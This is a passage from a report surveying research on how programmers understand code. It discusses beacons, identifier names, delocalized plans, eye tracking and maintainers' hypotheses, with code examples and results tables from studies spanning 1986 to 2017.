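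Missing lines test the same habit from another side. If someone deletes the `if` line from the sort above and closes up the indentation, this remains:

```
for i in range(len(a)):
    for j in range(len(a) - 1 - i):
        a[j], a[j + 1] = a[j + 1], a[j]
```

A bubble sort with its comparison removed reverses the list, but at a glance it still looks very much like a sort because it has two nested loops with a swap inside. The first pass moves the first item to the end, the second moves the new first item to the place before it, and so on. For the list 5, 9, 2, the first pass gives 9, 2, 5 and the second gives 2, 9, 5. A reader who stops at the swap will miss the change, which becomes clear after following the values through a single pass. Asking people to explain what was wrong with a program was therefore useful, because they could say "it sorts" from a beacon alone but needed some idea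 of how the sort works to explain the effect of a missing comparison.

### Procedure and variable names

The beacons in these experiments were mostly pieces of computation, including stereotyped fragments like the swap. Gellenbeck and Cook (1991) found that meaningful procedure (subroutine) names and meaningful variable names also serve as beacons for understanding a program at a high level.

A name, unlike a swap of two values, can misrepresent what a program does. A procedure named `sort_accounts` may not sort accounts if someone has since changed it, or if the programmer chose the name before writing the code. Readers rely on a convention that Tiemens, describing Elliot Soloway's work, gives as a rule: if a variable's name is a word, the word's meaning has something to do with the variable's purpose. Only if programmers follow this rule can a reader safely assume that `UserSelection` has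 more to do with input than `SquareRoot` does.

Researchers disagreed about which programmers need meaningful names. According to the appendix, Détienne (1988) showed experts programs one line at a time, with either meaningful or meaningless procedure names, and recorded what they said after each line. The experts used existing knowledge from the top down when the code contained "signposts", and worked from the bottom up when the algorithm was unfamiliar. Teasley (1994) compared meaningful variable names with nonsense ones. The nonsense names made it harder for novices to learn what a program did, but not to learn lower-level facts about it, and had no effect on experienced programmers.

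These results don't necessarily contradict Gellenbeck and Cook. An experienced reader can still recognise a familiar algorithm under nonsense names, while a novice can't and needs the names. On this reading, names and code fragments can stand in for each other, and removing one matters only when the reader can't use the other. Names would then be important to experts too when the code is unfamiliar or its purpose lies outside programming, because a reader can't work out from loops alone that a number is the length of a library loan. From 2006 onwards, researchers studied such effects in more detail in experiments on names.

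Programmers can also rely on a name and stop investigating too early. *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts* (Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz, 1993) describes an earlier finding by Nancy Pennington that the most skilled experts tied their guesses about a program's function to specific information in the code. Some less skilled experts made many speculative guesses from variable names and similar triggers, and never really checked them by working out what the code did. These programmers seem to have treated a name as conclusive, whereas in Brooks's theory a beacon only supports a hypothesis.

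### Labelling patterns in a longer program, 1993

Fix and colleagues wanted to know what a reader's understanding is like after more careful study. Their 135-line Pascal program handled student data and had a main part and nine subprograms, some nested inside others. It had meaningful names and a normal layout, but no documentation. Twenty professional programmers, with a median of seven years' experience, and 20 students who had just finished a first course in Pascal read it for 15 minutes. The experimenters then took the listing away and asked 11 questions.

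Two of the questions test almost directly whether participants recognised familiar code. In both, participants saw short segments from the program and wrote a few words about what each segment did. One question used moderately complex patterns: a search for the largest value in a list, a loop that reads and counts items until the file ends, a sort, and a binary search. The other used very simple patterns, such as adding one to a counter.

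| What participants had to do | Experts | Novices | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label complex patterns (of 4) | 3.7 | 1.7 | yes |
| Label simple patterns (of 4) | 4.0 | 3.7 | no |
| Describe the whole program's goals (of 7) | 6.15 | 5.50 | no |
| Describe what two subprograms were for (of 7) | 5.2 | 2.8 | yes |
| Describe how those two worked (of 4) | 2.90 | 0.85 | yes |
| Match procedures to the ones they call (of 7) | 6.03 | 3.40 | yes |
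| List procedure names (of 7) | 4.25 | 2.85 | no |

With 11 questions, one or two differences might look significant by chance, so the researchers lowered their usual threshold of .05 to .0045. The differences in labelling complex patterns and describing subprograms passed it easily. The difference in matching procedures only just passed, at .0043.

The novices had studied sorting, searching and finding a maximum in their course, yet on average they could label fewer than two of the four complex patterns. Evidently, people can be taught an algorithm and still not recognise it in someone else's program. Every expert labelled all four simple patterns correctly, so those patterns were too easy to separate the groups.

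When asked about goals, novices knew nearly as well as experts what the whole program was for, but they were much worse at saying what particular subprograms contributed, and very poor at saying how. In Brooks's terms, they had a good primary hypothesis but had bound little of the code to it. They could have got that hypothesis from the names alone, and Fix and colleagues had expected readers to be able to identify the overall goals without understanding the program in detail. Asking only what the program does would have shown little difference between the two groups.

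This experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about measuring understanding by recall. Experts did not list significantly more procedure names than novices, but they knew much more about which procedures called which. By the strict threshold, they were also no better at listing the important variables, yet they were much better at saying which variables stood for the same thing in different subprograms. Two people can remember nearly the same items from a program but differ greatly in how well they understand its workings, and a simple count of remembered lines would miss that difference.

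The labelling question is itself a flawed test of beacons, because the segments kept their meaningful names and everyone had already spent 15 minutes on the whole program. An expert might have recognised the sort by its swap, by a variable's name, or by remembering the procedure it came from. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by showing the same segments with neutral names to people who had never seen the program, though they would have learned less about how people understand a whole program.

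### Asking readers which lines matter, 2002

By the end of the 1990s, researchers had good evidence that experts use some familiar parts of a program to work out its function, but much weaker evidence about which parts. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) complained that earlier researchers had picked their beacons by intuition. An expert programmer decided which lines of a program were beacons, then tested whether other experts remembered them.

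This way of choosing lines is partly circular. An experienced researcher and an experienced participant will probably consider the same lines of a sorting program important. If the participant then remembers the lines the researcher chose, the two agree on what is important, but their agreement may have nothing to do with how the participant worked out what the program did. The lines that matter most to a program's operation aren't always the ones that best indicate its purpose. In `overdue`, the `break` on line 16 is essential, but `break` occurs in many kinds of loops and so indicates very little about the program's purpose. Line 1, `import csv`, calculates nothing, but a reader can immediately infer from it that the program probably handles a table of data.

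Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck ran three experiments, with 45, 30 and 19 participants. In the first, people rated lines of code, and the most revealing ratings concern lines that set a midpoint or a limit. These lines are typical of a binary search, which finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. In Python, it might look like this:

```
low = 0
high = len(names) - 1
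while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) // 2
    if names[mid] == wanted:
        print("found at", mid)
        break
    if names[mid] < wanted:
        low = mid + 1
    else:
        high = mid - 1
```

`low` and `high` are the limits of the part still to search. The program checks the name in the middle. If that name comes too early in the alphabet, `low` moves up to just past the middle, and if it comes too late, `high` moves down. With 1,000 names, the program never checks more than ten.

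The advanced programmers gave midpoint and limit-setting lines lower ratings, although a researcher choosing beacons by intuition would almost certainly include the midpoint line because binary search depends on it. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck suggest this is because these lines also occur in other programs. Code that splits a list in two before sorting each half also calculates a midpoint, and any program that works through part of a list has to set limits. If so, advanced programmers were judging something close to diagnostic strength, not only whether a binary search needs the line.

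This knowledge would be useful, and a beginner can hardly have it. A student who has met midpoints only in a lesson on binary search has no reason to think that they occur anywhere else. Programmers learn the other cases through experience, which would therefore make some beacons less convincing to experts and others easier for them to recognise. The recall studies would not have revealed this, because they measured only whether experts did better on beacons.

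Advanced readers may instead have given the midpoint line low ratings because they had already recognised the search from an earlier line, or because they found the midpoint line too routine to deserve a high score. The experimenters could separate these possibilities by showing the midpoint line alone and asking what kind of program it probably came from. If advanced programmers named several kinds and beginners named only binary search, that would support the original suggestion.

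Rating one line at a time can also miss evidence that lies in a combination of lines. Many programs calculate a midpoint, and many compare a value with a target, but far fewer compare the middle value with the target and then use the midpoint to move a limit. A reader could give every line of the search a middling rating and still be certain, from the lines together, that it is a binary search.

The second experiment had 30 people identify lines, and the two published rates of correct answers were 63% and 66%. They were much less reliable than the image of an expert spotting a beacon at a glance suggests, but the task was unlike normal reading, in which a programmer has the surrounding code and usually some idea of the program's purpose.

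### What eye movements add

The third experiment tracked the eyes of 19 people as they read. Eye tracking records fixations, the brief pauses during which the eye takes in detail, so it shows which lines a reader looks at, in what order and for how long. Its advantage over recall is that it records the reading itself, not what the reader reconstructs afterwards. *A Comparison of Novice Coders' Approaches to Reading Code*, a later eye-tracking paper, cites Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck for the finding that experts were more likely to fixate on beacons. The paper's examples of beacons are function headers, which give a function's name and inputs, and common conventions such as finding the middle element of an array.

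It can be true both that experts look at the middle of an array, as in that last example, and that advanced programmers rated midpoint lines lower. An expert may look at `mid = (low + high) // 2` to check it, since mistakes in the midpoint or the limits are easy to make in a binary search, even if the line did little to help the expert identify the program. A long look may also mean only that a line has a lot in it. This one contains three variables and some arithmetic, so it takes longer to read than `else`. For a novice, a long look could just as well mean confusion.

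Total viewing time alone doesn't show that readers used a line to understand the program. Researchers can control for the length and complexity of lines, which removes one other explanation for longer viewing, but the order of events would help more. If readers look at a line and then say for the first time that the program is a search, the line may have prompted the idea. If they say so first and return to the line later, they are more likely to be checking the idea, but total viewing time doesn't distinguish the two cases.

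There may also be less eye-tracking evidence than the number of publications suggests. *How Do We Read Algorithms?*, an earlier study by Crosby and Stelovsky at the University of Hawaii, likewise had 19 people read a binary search. The experience groups differ in size between the two publications, so these may be separate experiments, but they are too similar to count safely as two independent confirmations.

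Détienne's procedure of 1988 is one way to identify beacons from readers' responses rather than choosing them in advance. Readers see a sorting program one line at a time and say what they think after each line, so the researcher can note when they first recognize it as a sort. Repeating this with the lines in several orders would show whether the swap prompts the idea wherever it appears, or only after the loops. Reading this way is slow and artificial, and it prevents people from skimming a listing for something familiar, as Brooks thought they do.

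Programmers might not all choose the same beacons. According to the appendix's summary, Vessey (1987) found that programmers' knowledge structures varied greatly and showed no sign of following standard scripts. Gilmore and Green (1988) concluded that the plans programmers recognise are specific to a programming language. A list of beacons based on one group's average ratings, in one language, may therefore fit few individual readers well. Two experts could notice different lines if one learned to sort with a swap and the other has only ever called a ready-made `sort`.

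A researcher could also start without readers, using counts from a large collection of programs with known functions to measure how strongly a midpoint calculation indicates what a program does. A second experiment could then test whether readers' ratings follow these counts, and whether experts' ratings follow them more closely than novices' do. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck's explanation of the low midpoint ratings predicts that they would.

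## Hypotheses in larger programs, 1986 to 2004

Most beacon experiments used short programs, often a single sort or search, but maintainers work on much longer ones. In their 1995 survey, von Mayrhauser and Vans called a program small if it had fewer than 900 lines and large if it had more than 40,000, and they found only one relevant experiment with a large program. By that standard, most programs in this section are also small, but they are too long for anyone to see all the code at once.

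### Plans with scattered parts

For *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) videotaped six professional programmers who talked aloud as they added a feature to a 300-line FORTRAN program. The program kept a small personnel database, and the new feature would let users restore a deleted record during the same session. Three of the six finished in the 90 minutes allowed.

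Letovsky and Soloway use the word "plan" for a standard technique that achieves some goal. For example, a program can keep a running total by setting a variable to zero, then adding each new number to it. If a plan's lines are next to each other, a reader can usually recognise it from one or two of them. Letovsky and Soloway call a plan "delocalized" when its lines are scattered through the program. A reader who sees one of those lines may not know that the others exist.

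One programmer wrote the restore routine by copying the delete routine and adapting it. In the original he came across this line:

```
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

According to the documentation, `NCHNGE` held the number of changes to the database during the session. He wondered aloud whether restoring a record was a change, guessed that it was, and kept the line. The rest of the plan was in the main program, which he wasn't looking at:

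```
IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB( ... )
```

This line writes the database to its file at the end of the session only if the count is not zero. A user who deletes a record and then restores it has changed nothing overall, so the restore routine should have subtracted one from the count. With the copied line, the count reaches two and the program writes the file unnecessarily.

Letovsky and Soloway think this programmer would have made the right decision if he had seen the second line, because it reveals the plan. So the program contained a good beacon, but it was far from the code he was changing. The line he saw was weak evidence, since programs count things for many reasons. The documentation was accurate but explained only what the variable held, not why the program needed it. Letovsky and Soloway recommend documenting both, though they had not yet tested whether this helps.

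A second line in the delete routine, `IREC = 0`, caused more trouble. `IREC` normally gives the position of the current record, and according to the documentation, zero means there is no such record. Setting it to zero here stops a search routine elsewhere from reusing the deleted record for the next command. Four of the six programmers reacted visibly to the line. One was so confused that he traced the value through the program until he found out what it did. A more experienced programmer immediately decided that a deleted record should naturally have no position. This explanation fits the documentation but is wrong, and his version of the program made an unnecessary search whenever someone restored a record right after deleting it.

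In Brooks's model, a line that fits no hypothesis is a sign to the reader that something is missing. The experienced programmer could explain the line as soon as he saw it, so he had no such sign and learned less than the confused programmer, who had to investigate.

Letovsky and Soloway suggest that programmers are most likely to accept a guess without checking it when the guess is plausible, checking looks laborious, and little seems to depend on the answer. Both mistakes here only waste computer time, so the programmers may have been right not to spend longer checking. The study had no version of the program with the scattered lines placed together, so it shows how a local reading can go wrong, but not how much more often this happens when a plan is scattered.

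### Control flow before purpose

Brooks thought that understanding starts with a program's purpose. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, had also expected purpose to dominate in programmers' memory of a program, but her first study suggested otherwise. Eighty professional programmers, half working mainly in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, each read eight 15-line segments from real programs. They had four and a half minutes for each segment, with questions in between, and then said whether particular lines came from it.

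One segment calculates the average size of clients' orders. Three of its lines show how the test worked:

```
 2  MOVE ZERO TO TOTAL-ORDERS.
 4  READ ORDER-FILE INTO ORDER-REC.
13  ADD ORDER-REC-QUANT TO TOTAL-ORDERS.
```

Lines 2 and 4 belong to the same block of setup code, which runs before a loop. Lines 2 and 13 both help keep a running total, but line 13 is inside the loop. People usually recognise an item faster if they have just seen one stored close to it in memory. Programmers should therefore recognise line 2 faster after line 4 if they organise a program by control flow, the order in which its statements run, and faster after line 13 if they organise it by purpose.

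Across all the segments, programmers responded 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same block than after one with the same purpose. Among the quarter of programmers with the best comprehension scores, the difference was 237 milliseconds. Correct responses took about 2.7 seconds, so the average effect is small. It was statistically significant across programmers but just missed significance across the lines tested, so we can be less sure that other lines would give the same result.

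The answers to the comprehension questions suggest the same conclusion. The examples below paraphrase questions about the orders segment, but the error rates cover all eight segments.

| Question about | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does the total start at zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Does the program count the last record in the file? | 21% |
| Data flow | Does the number of clients affect the average for active clients? | 28% |
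| State | Does the record's ID have a known value when the program reaches the exit? | 30% |
| Function | Does the program compute an average? | 34% |

The high figure for function came mainly from the COBOL programmers. The FORTRAN programmers did better on function than on data flow or state.

Forty of the 80, from the top and bottom quarters on comprehension, returned for a second study. They spent 45 minutes studying a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to plan space for cables in buildings, without knowing what change they would have to make. Then they answered questions from memory. They did best on control flow, slightly less well on data flow, and worse on function. In their written summaries, 57% of the statements described procedure and 13% described function. They then had 30 minutes to modify the program, after which they made fewer errors on questions about data flow and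 function than on questions about control flow.

This contradicts Brooks less than it might seem to. In the first study, people had no title or description to suggest a primary hypothesis. In the second, the opening comments suggested one by explaining that the program kept track of wiring and the space for it, but people didn't know how the parts served that purpose. For example, one function question was whether the program reports the points that exceed a certain index. A reader could know that the program manages cable space and still not know the answer.

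Both studies also tested what people remembered, which may differ from how they came to understand the code. A programmer could make sense of a loop by guessing its purpose and still remember it as a loop.

Pennington's results are a bigger problem for Brooks's claim that bottom-up reading is only a degenerate special case. The programmers were professionals with about ten years' experience, and they seem to have normally read unfamiliar code by working upwards from control flow. Pennington could not tell whether this order comes naturally or reflects their training and their languages, FORTRAN and COBOL, in which programs set out the sequence of steps explicitly and leave readers to infer the purpose.

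Half of the programmers in the second study thought aloud, and *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986) compared the strategies of the best and worst readers. Some of the weakest jumped from a variable name or a single action to a conclusion about the building, a habit that Fix and colleagues later mentioned. Others in the weak group followed the listing in great detail but rarely asked why the program needed each step.

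The best readers moved back and forth between the code and the building. They worked out what a procedure did, translated that into cables and spaces, and returned to the code if the result made no sense. They also made predictions based on the building and checked them in the code. Brooks's model describes the second kind of check well. It describes the first less fully, in which readers start from the code and test their understanding against what they know about buildings.

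### Reading for a particular change

Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, obtained results much closer to Brooks's description. Their 12 participants had 4 to 15 years of programming experience and regularly worked with large programs. The program was a well-structured but uncommented text formatter, 636 lines of Pascal with a short main part and 39 procedures and functions. Each participant had to make one of four changes: add boldface, change how underlining worked, centre headers and footers automatically, or change the default footer.

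Participants first read a summary of the program and descriptions of all four changes. They then asked for one piece of information at a time, such as the code of a procedure, a description of it, or a chart of which procedures call which. They explained each request aloud. The changes took them between 15 and 44 minutes.

On average, participants looked at only a fifth of the procedures and functions, and less than a third of the lines. Nobody looked at more than about half of the code. The average participant never came across any mention of roughly a quarter of the procedures. Koenemann and Robertson concluded that people read only what they thought was relevant to their change.

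Names often served as beacons in this search. One participant first read `leadbl` as "lead balloon", then settled on "leading blanks". Others saw `putfoot` and correctly guessed that there would be a `puthead` somewhere. Those who had to centre the headers also guessed that a procedure named `page` would deal with them, because the formatter's page command starts a new page. They based this prediction on their knowledge of documents and used the name to decide where to look.

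Participants worked bottom-up when they reached code that they had to change or copy, and when they had no adequate hypothesis or their hypothesis had failed. Over all four tasks, Koenemann and Robertson found only two cases in which someone worked intensively through the execution of a piece of code to understand it. Brooks's model fits the search for the right procedure, but programmers still had to read its statements closely once they had found it.

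A quarter of the procedures and functions were not read by any of the 12 participants. Most were small, with names such as `max` and `isdigit`, and participants seem to have assumed that these did what their names suggested. That is sensible in a well-written program, but they could have missed a misleading name. Participants generally did well, though they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program, as Letovsky and Soloway's participants had. Koenemann and Robertson thought most of these mistakes would have become obvious if participants had been able to run their modified programs.

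Pennington's programmers seemed to work upwards from control flow. These programmers read top-down, most likely because they knew what they had to change before they opened the code. Pennington's second group spent 45 minutes preparing for an unknown task, so they had no good reason to skip anything. The formatter also dealt with pages, headers and underlining, which any programmer understands. Having to ask for one piece at a time may also have discouraged browsing, although participants said they had worked in their normal way.

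### Maintainers at work

For her 1996 thesis, Vans observed 11 professional maintainers doing their own jobs, mostly on programs of 50,000 to 80,000 lines. She recorded them thinking aloud in sessions of about two hours, then identified their hypotheses and sorted them into three levels: the application and its domain, the function of a procedure or algorithm, and details of the code, such as a variable's value or the order in which statements run.

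| Task | People | Domain | Function | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a program | 2 | 65 | 20 | 6 | 91 |
| Correcting faults | 4 | 77 | 64 | 65 | 206 |
| Adding a feature | 2 | 18 | 5 | 41 | 64 |
| General understanding | 3 | 82 | 55 | 63 | 200 |
| All | 11 | 242 | 144 | 175 | 561 |

That is an average of 51 hypotheses per person, or about one every two or three minutes, so hypotheses were evidently common in real maintenance. Many were modest. For example, one maintainer guessed that a variable called `TMODE` controlled whether the program echoed text to the screen.

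The differences between tasks are less reliable because each task had only a few people, with different habits. Of the three people trying to gain a general understanding, one worked systematically through the code and made most of the code-level guesses, while another read more selectively and made most of the domain-level ones.

Vans calls the domain level "top-down", but a maintainer can guess what a program does for its users either before reading any code or after noticing something in it. The 242 hypotheses at that level therefore don't show how often people reasoned from the top down. To find that out, a researcher has to look at what came before each hypothesis.

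Maintainers also moved between levels. Vans gives the example of someone who moves from function to code by guessing that a program uses a bubble sort and then reading the comments to find it. Von Mayrhauser and Vans built a model around such moves, combining top-down reading with Pennington's two kinds of bottom-up understanding. In their model, a programmer reading unfamiliar statements may recognise a beacon for sorting, hypothesise that the code sorts something, and start looking for the other parts of a sort. If the search leads to code the programmer can't identify, they go back to reading statement by statement.

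Vans also found that one maintainer, who was moving a program to another type of computer, usually abandoned a hypothesis if checking it looked too difficult for what he would gain. Brooks's model doesn't emphasise this reason, which differs from rejecting a hypothesis because the code contradicts it. An abandoned hypothesis may well be correct, but the programmer has found an easier way to finish the job.

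### Confirming a guess or starting one

A beacon can therefore enter the process at two points, and in 2004 O'Brien and colleagues named the two cases. In expectation-based comprehension, the programmer already expects the code to do something and finds a beacon that confirms this expectation. The participants who predicted `puthead` and then looked for it were reading this way. In inference-based comprehension, the programmer has no such expectation, but notices a familiar piece of code and infers its function. In von Mayrhauser and Vans's example, the programmer does this when recognising a sort while working through unfamiliar statements.

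The distinction affects how confident a beacon can make a reader. In the invented example near the start of the report, noticing a swap multiplied the odds of a sort by eight, which brought them to only 8:19. If the reader had already had good reason to put the odds at 1:1, the same swap would have raised them to 8:1, a probability of about 89%.

When the beacon prompts the guess, the reader may also count the same evidence twice. Having thought of a sort because of the swap, the reader may look back at the swap and feel that it confirms the idea. The odds would then appear to be 64:19, or about 77%, although the reader has learned nothing new. To test the guess, the reader needs a different clue, such as a comparison before the swap or a later part of the program that relies on the order.

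Programmers' expectations come mainly from knowledge of the domain. According to von Mayrhauser and Vans, a programmer could in theory understand new code entirely from the top down, but only after mastering code that did the same task and had exactly the same structure. Few maintenance jobs meet that condition. Shaft and Vessey had already found that programmers read more from the bottom up in unfamiliar domains than in familiar ones.

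Programmers without domain knowledge still form hypotheses, but about different things. Two of the 11 maintainers whom Vans observed knew the programming language well but not the domain. Together they made 24 of the 242 domain-level hypotheses, or 12 each, compared with an average of 24 for the other nine. These two maintainers' hypotheses about the code tended to concern the order of execution and the meaning of unfamiliar syntax. The comparison is only suggestive, because a few talkative people could account for the difference. Among the five maintainers who knew both the domain and the language, one person made 84% of the group's domain-level hypotheses.

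## Names, broken expectations and brain scans, 2006 to 2026

The programmers Koenemann and Robertson studied navigated a text formatter largely by the names in its code, and skipped procedures whose names seemed clear enough. Gellenbeck and Cook had also found that names can act as beacons. From 2006, larger experiments measured how much good names help, and a smaller one gave some indication of the harm bad names can do.

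### Words, abbreviations and letters

Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues (2006) addressed identifier names in a conference paper, *What's in a Name?*, and later described a study of 128 people in *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory*. About a quarter of the participants were students, and some of the professionals had more than 40 years' experience. Each person read up to 12 functions of 8 to 36 lines, without comments and with the function's name hidden. Each function had three versions, which used full words, abbreviations or initials as identifiers.

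One of the functions finds prime numbers by crossing out the multiples of each prime. The crossing-out line looks like this in the three versions:

```
isPrimeNumber[factor * prime] = false;
isPriNum[fac * pri] = false;
pn[f * p] = false;
```

Participants read a function for a minute or two, then described its purpose from memory. Two of the researchers independently scored each description from 0 to 5 and gave the same score 78% of the time. Participants understood functions best when the names were full words, but the difference between words and abbreviations was often not statistically significant. Names with fewer syllables were easier to remember, so Lawrie and colleagues think a good abbreviation may sometimes be the better choice.

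Asking people to describe the code's purpose favors the full-word version, because someone who remembers only the name `isPrimeNumber` can write "finds prime numbers" and score well without having understood the crossing-out.

In 2017, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, reported an experiment that is harder to pass on names alone. They asked 72 professional C# developers to find mistakes in 15-line functions. A comment at the top of each function explained what it should do. One function should join two lists of equal length, but its last assignment contains a mistake:

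```
result[index + 1] = second;
```

The line should add `length` to the index instead of 1. Given the lists `[1, 2]` and `[3, 4]`, the faulty function returns `[1, 2, 4, 0]`. In the version that uses letters as variable names, the same line is `e[f + 1] = h`. The comment lists the meaning of every variable, so a developer who has forgotten what `e` and `h` stand for can look them up.

Each developer looked for three mistakes of this kind, one with each style of name, and then for three syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon.

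| Names | Mistakes in logic found per minute | Syntax errors found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.78 | 1.76 |
| Abbreviations | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Letters | 0.66 | 1.96 |

Words made developers 19% faster at finding mistakes in logic. The standardised effect, which is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person, was 0.32. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 63 in 100 developers would be faster with words. Names made no significant difference to finding syntax errors, which readers can find without knowing what a variable means.

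Some of the gain from words may come from fewer lookups, since developers spent less time on the opening comment, which listed what the names meant, when the code used words. Real code rarely has such a list, so letters could do more harm there. Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed to find a mistake in three attempts, which would understate the harm if letters caused more of these failures.

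The two studies disagree about abbreviations. Lawrie's were often about as good as words, while Hofmeister's were no better than letters. Hofmeister and colleagues attribute this to their method of abbreviating, which removed the vowels and usually kept three consonants, so `result` became `rsl` and `second` became `scn`. The original name is much easier to guess from an abbreviation like `isPriNum`.

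A similar web-based study of 88 Java developers, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, compared short names with longer, more descriptive ones. Developers found logic errors about 14% faster with the descriptive names, but again were no faster at finding syntax errors. They also changed their reading direction less often, perhaps because they had less need to go back and check what something was.

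### When a name misleads

A misleading name makes a wrong hypothesis about the code seem more likely, while a meaningless name gives the reader no evidence either way. None of these three studies was designed to test misleading names. Avidan and Feitelson's *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, also from 2017, wasn't either, but its materials turned out to contain some.

Avidan and Feitelson had nine professional developers in Israel explain six methods (Java's term for functions) from popular code libraries, and hid the name of each method. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others began with `a`, `b`, `c` and so on, and explained the method as well as they could. They then saw the real names of either the parameters, which are the method's inputs, or the local variables, which it uses internally, and finally the remaining names.

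| Method | Minutes with real names | Minutes starting from letters |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 | 7–19 |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 | 12.5–22 |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 | 15–18 |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10, two of four wrong | 8–12, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | one wrong, one gave up after 21 | about the same, all correct |

Readers with the real names were significantly faster on the first three methods. `reverse` shows one way a name can help. It reverses part of a list, up to but not including an end position, so the code subtracts one from that position. None of the readers who started with letters instead of the real names understood the `- 1` until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`. One said he had seen the subtraction from the start but hadn't interpreted it correctly.

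`replaceChars` takes a text and two sets of characters, and replaces each character in the first set with its counterpart in the second. The parameter names `searchChars` and `replaceChars` led three of the four readers who saw the real names to think that it replaced one whole string with another. If the text is "a cab", the first set is "ab" and the second is "xy", the method returns "x cxy", but a reader who expects whole-string replacement would predict "a cxy". One of the three corrected himself after looking at the code more closely, and the other two kept their first guess.

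`abbreviateMiddle` shortens a text by cutting out its middle. One of its variables holds a number but is named `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". Another is named just `length`, and readers asked what it was the length of.

Avidan and Feitelson concluded that readers did better without the original names in these two methods. They are probably right, but the evidence is weak. They ran no statistical test on the wrong answers. If four people also read `replaceChars` starting from letters, chance alone would put both wrong answers in the other group about one time in five.

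The readers who started with letters later saw the real names, and could change their answer each time new names appeared. For `replaceChars`, they always understood the method once they saw the first set of names, so the names that misled one group helped the other. The order may explain this. A reader who sees `searchChars` first may form a guess and interpret the code to fit it, whereas someone who has already worked through the loops can check the name against what the code does. Brooks expected readers to hold on to an early hypothesis like this. A direct comparison of misleading and meaningless names would need a group that saw only letters and gave a single answer.

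Wiedenbeck had already misled programmers about what a program did by planting false beacons in it, which makes it more plausible that misleading names do harm. But she compared whole programs with and without false beacons, so her result doesn't show how much harm a bad variable name does.

It is also unclear how common such names are. Avidan and Feitelson had not selected methods for their poor names, so they were surprised to find such names in three of their six methods, and took this as a sign that bad names are fairly common. But they had searched more than 200 classes and rejected methods whose purpose was easy to guess, which would tend to remove well-named code and raise the share with bad names.

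### Experience and broken expectations

Programmers form expectations from the arrangement of code as well as from names. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people to predict the exact output of ten small Python programs. On average, the participants had two years of experience with Python and about seven years of programming experience overall. Each program had two or three slightly different versions, and each person saw one randomly chosen version of each program.

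One program prints three results. In Python, `+` adds two numbers but joins two pieces of text, so `"5" + "3"` gives 53. Two of the program's versions differ only in how they combine the numbers:

| Values | First version | Output | Second version | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 4`, `b = 3` | `a * b` | 12 | `a + b` | 7 |
| `c = 7`, `d = 2` | `c * d` | 14 | `c + d` | 9 |
| `e = "5"`, `f = "3"` | `e + f` | 53 | `e + f` | 53 |

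The last row is the same in both versions. In the second version, a reader has just added two pairs of numbers and may expect to add again, which would give 8. The quotation marks are the only sign that `e` and `f` are text. The first version has no earlier `+` to create this expectation.

Hansen and colleagues expected more people to answer 8 in the second version, but found no significant difference in scores. About 11% of people made the mistake across all versions. However, the second version slowed people down more the longer they had been programming, by an estimated 3.3 seconds per year of experience. Hansen and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers have learned to expect the same operator to keep the same meaning within a few lines, since it usually does.

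They describe this as experience hurting performance. That may be too harsh, since the experienced programmers took longer but were no less accurate. They may have noticed something unusual and stopped to check it, which is a sensible response to a misleading cue.

Another program provides better evidence of harm. It filters a list `x` to get 8, 7, 9, and a list `y` to get 1, 0, 8, 1. It then prints the numbers that the original lists have in common, which are 8, 9 and 0. Ignoring the filtered lists looks like a mistake, and 22% of people answered just 8, the only number those lists share. One participant explained afterwards that comparing the filtered lists had seemed the logical next step.

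People with more Python experience were more likely to give this answer. The statistical evidence is hard to judge because the article's text gives p < 0.5, which would be no evidence at all, while its table marks the effect as significant. The 0.5 is probably a misprint for 0.05. Hansen and colleagues predicted that making the comparison before the filtering would eliminate the error, but they didn't test a version that did this, so they couldn't confirm that the order of the code caused the error. They also ran many comparisons across ten programs, so one or two surprising effects of experience could be due to chance.

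Experience helped with some other broken expectations. In one program, the functions were defined in a different order from the one they were called in. This slowed people down, but it slowed those who knew Python well less. In another program, two functions named `add_1` and `twice` change only their own copy of a number and never return it. The program starts with 4 and calls each function two times, but still prints 4. Anyone who trusts the names will go from 4 to 5, 10, 11 and then 22, and expect it to print 22. More experienced people were less likely to give that answer, though around half of all participants got the program wrong.

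Blank lines caused even more trouble, and experience made no significant difference. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to a loop, and blank lines have no effect. But when two blank lines separated a loop's last statement from the rest of the loop, 59% of people thought the statement was outside it, compared with 15% when there was no gap.

Hansen and colleagues explain these differences by suggesting that experience protects programmers only from surprises they have learned to watch for. Real programs often define functions out of order but seldom switch from adding numbers to joining text within a few lines. This explanation is plausible and fits what Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck thought about midpoint lines, but Hansen and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results.

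### Beacons in a brain scanner

Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, looked for the effect of beacons in the brain. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the extra oxygenated blood that flows to an active area of the brain over several seconds. Researchers often interpret lower activation on the same kind of task as a sign that the person is working more efficiently.

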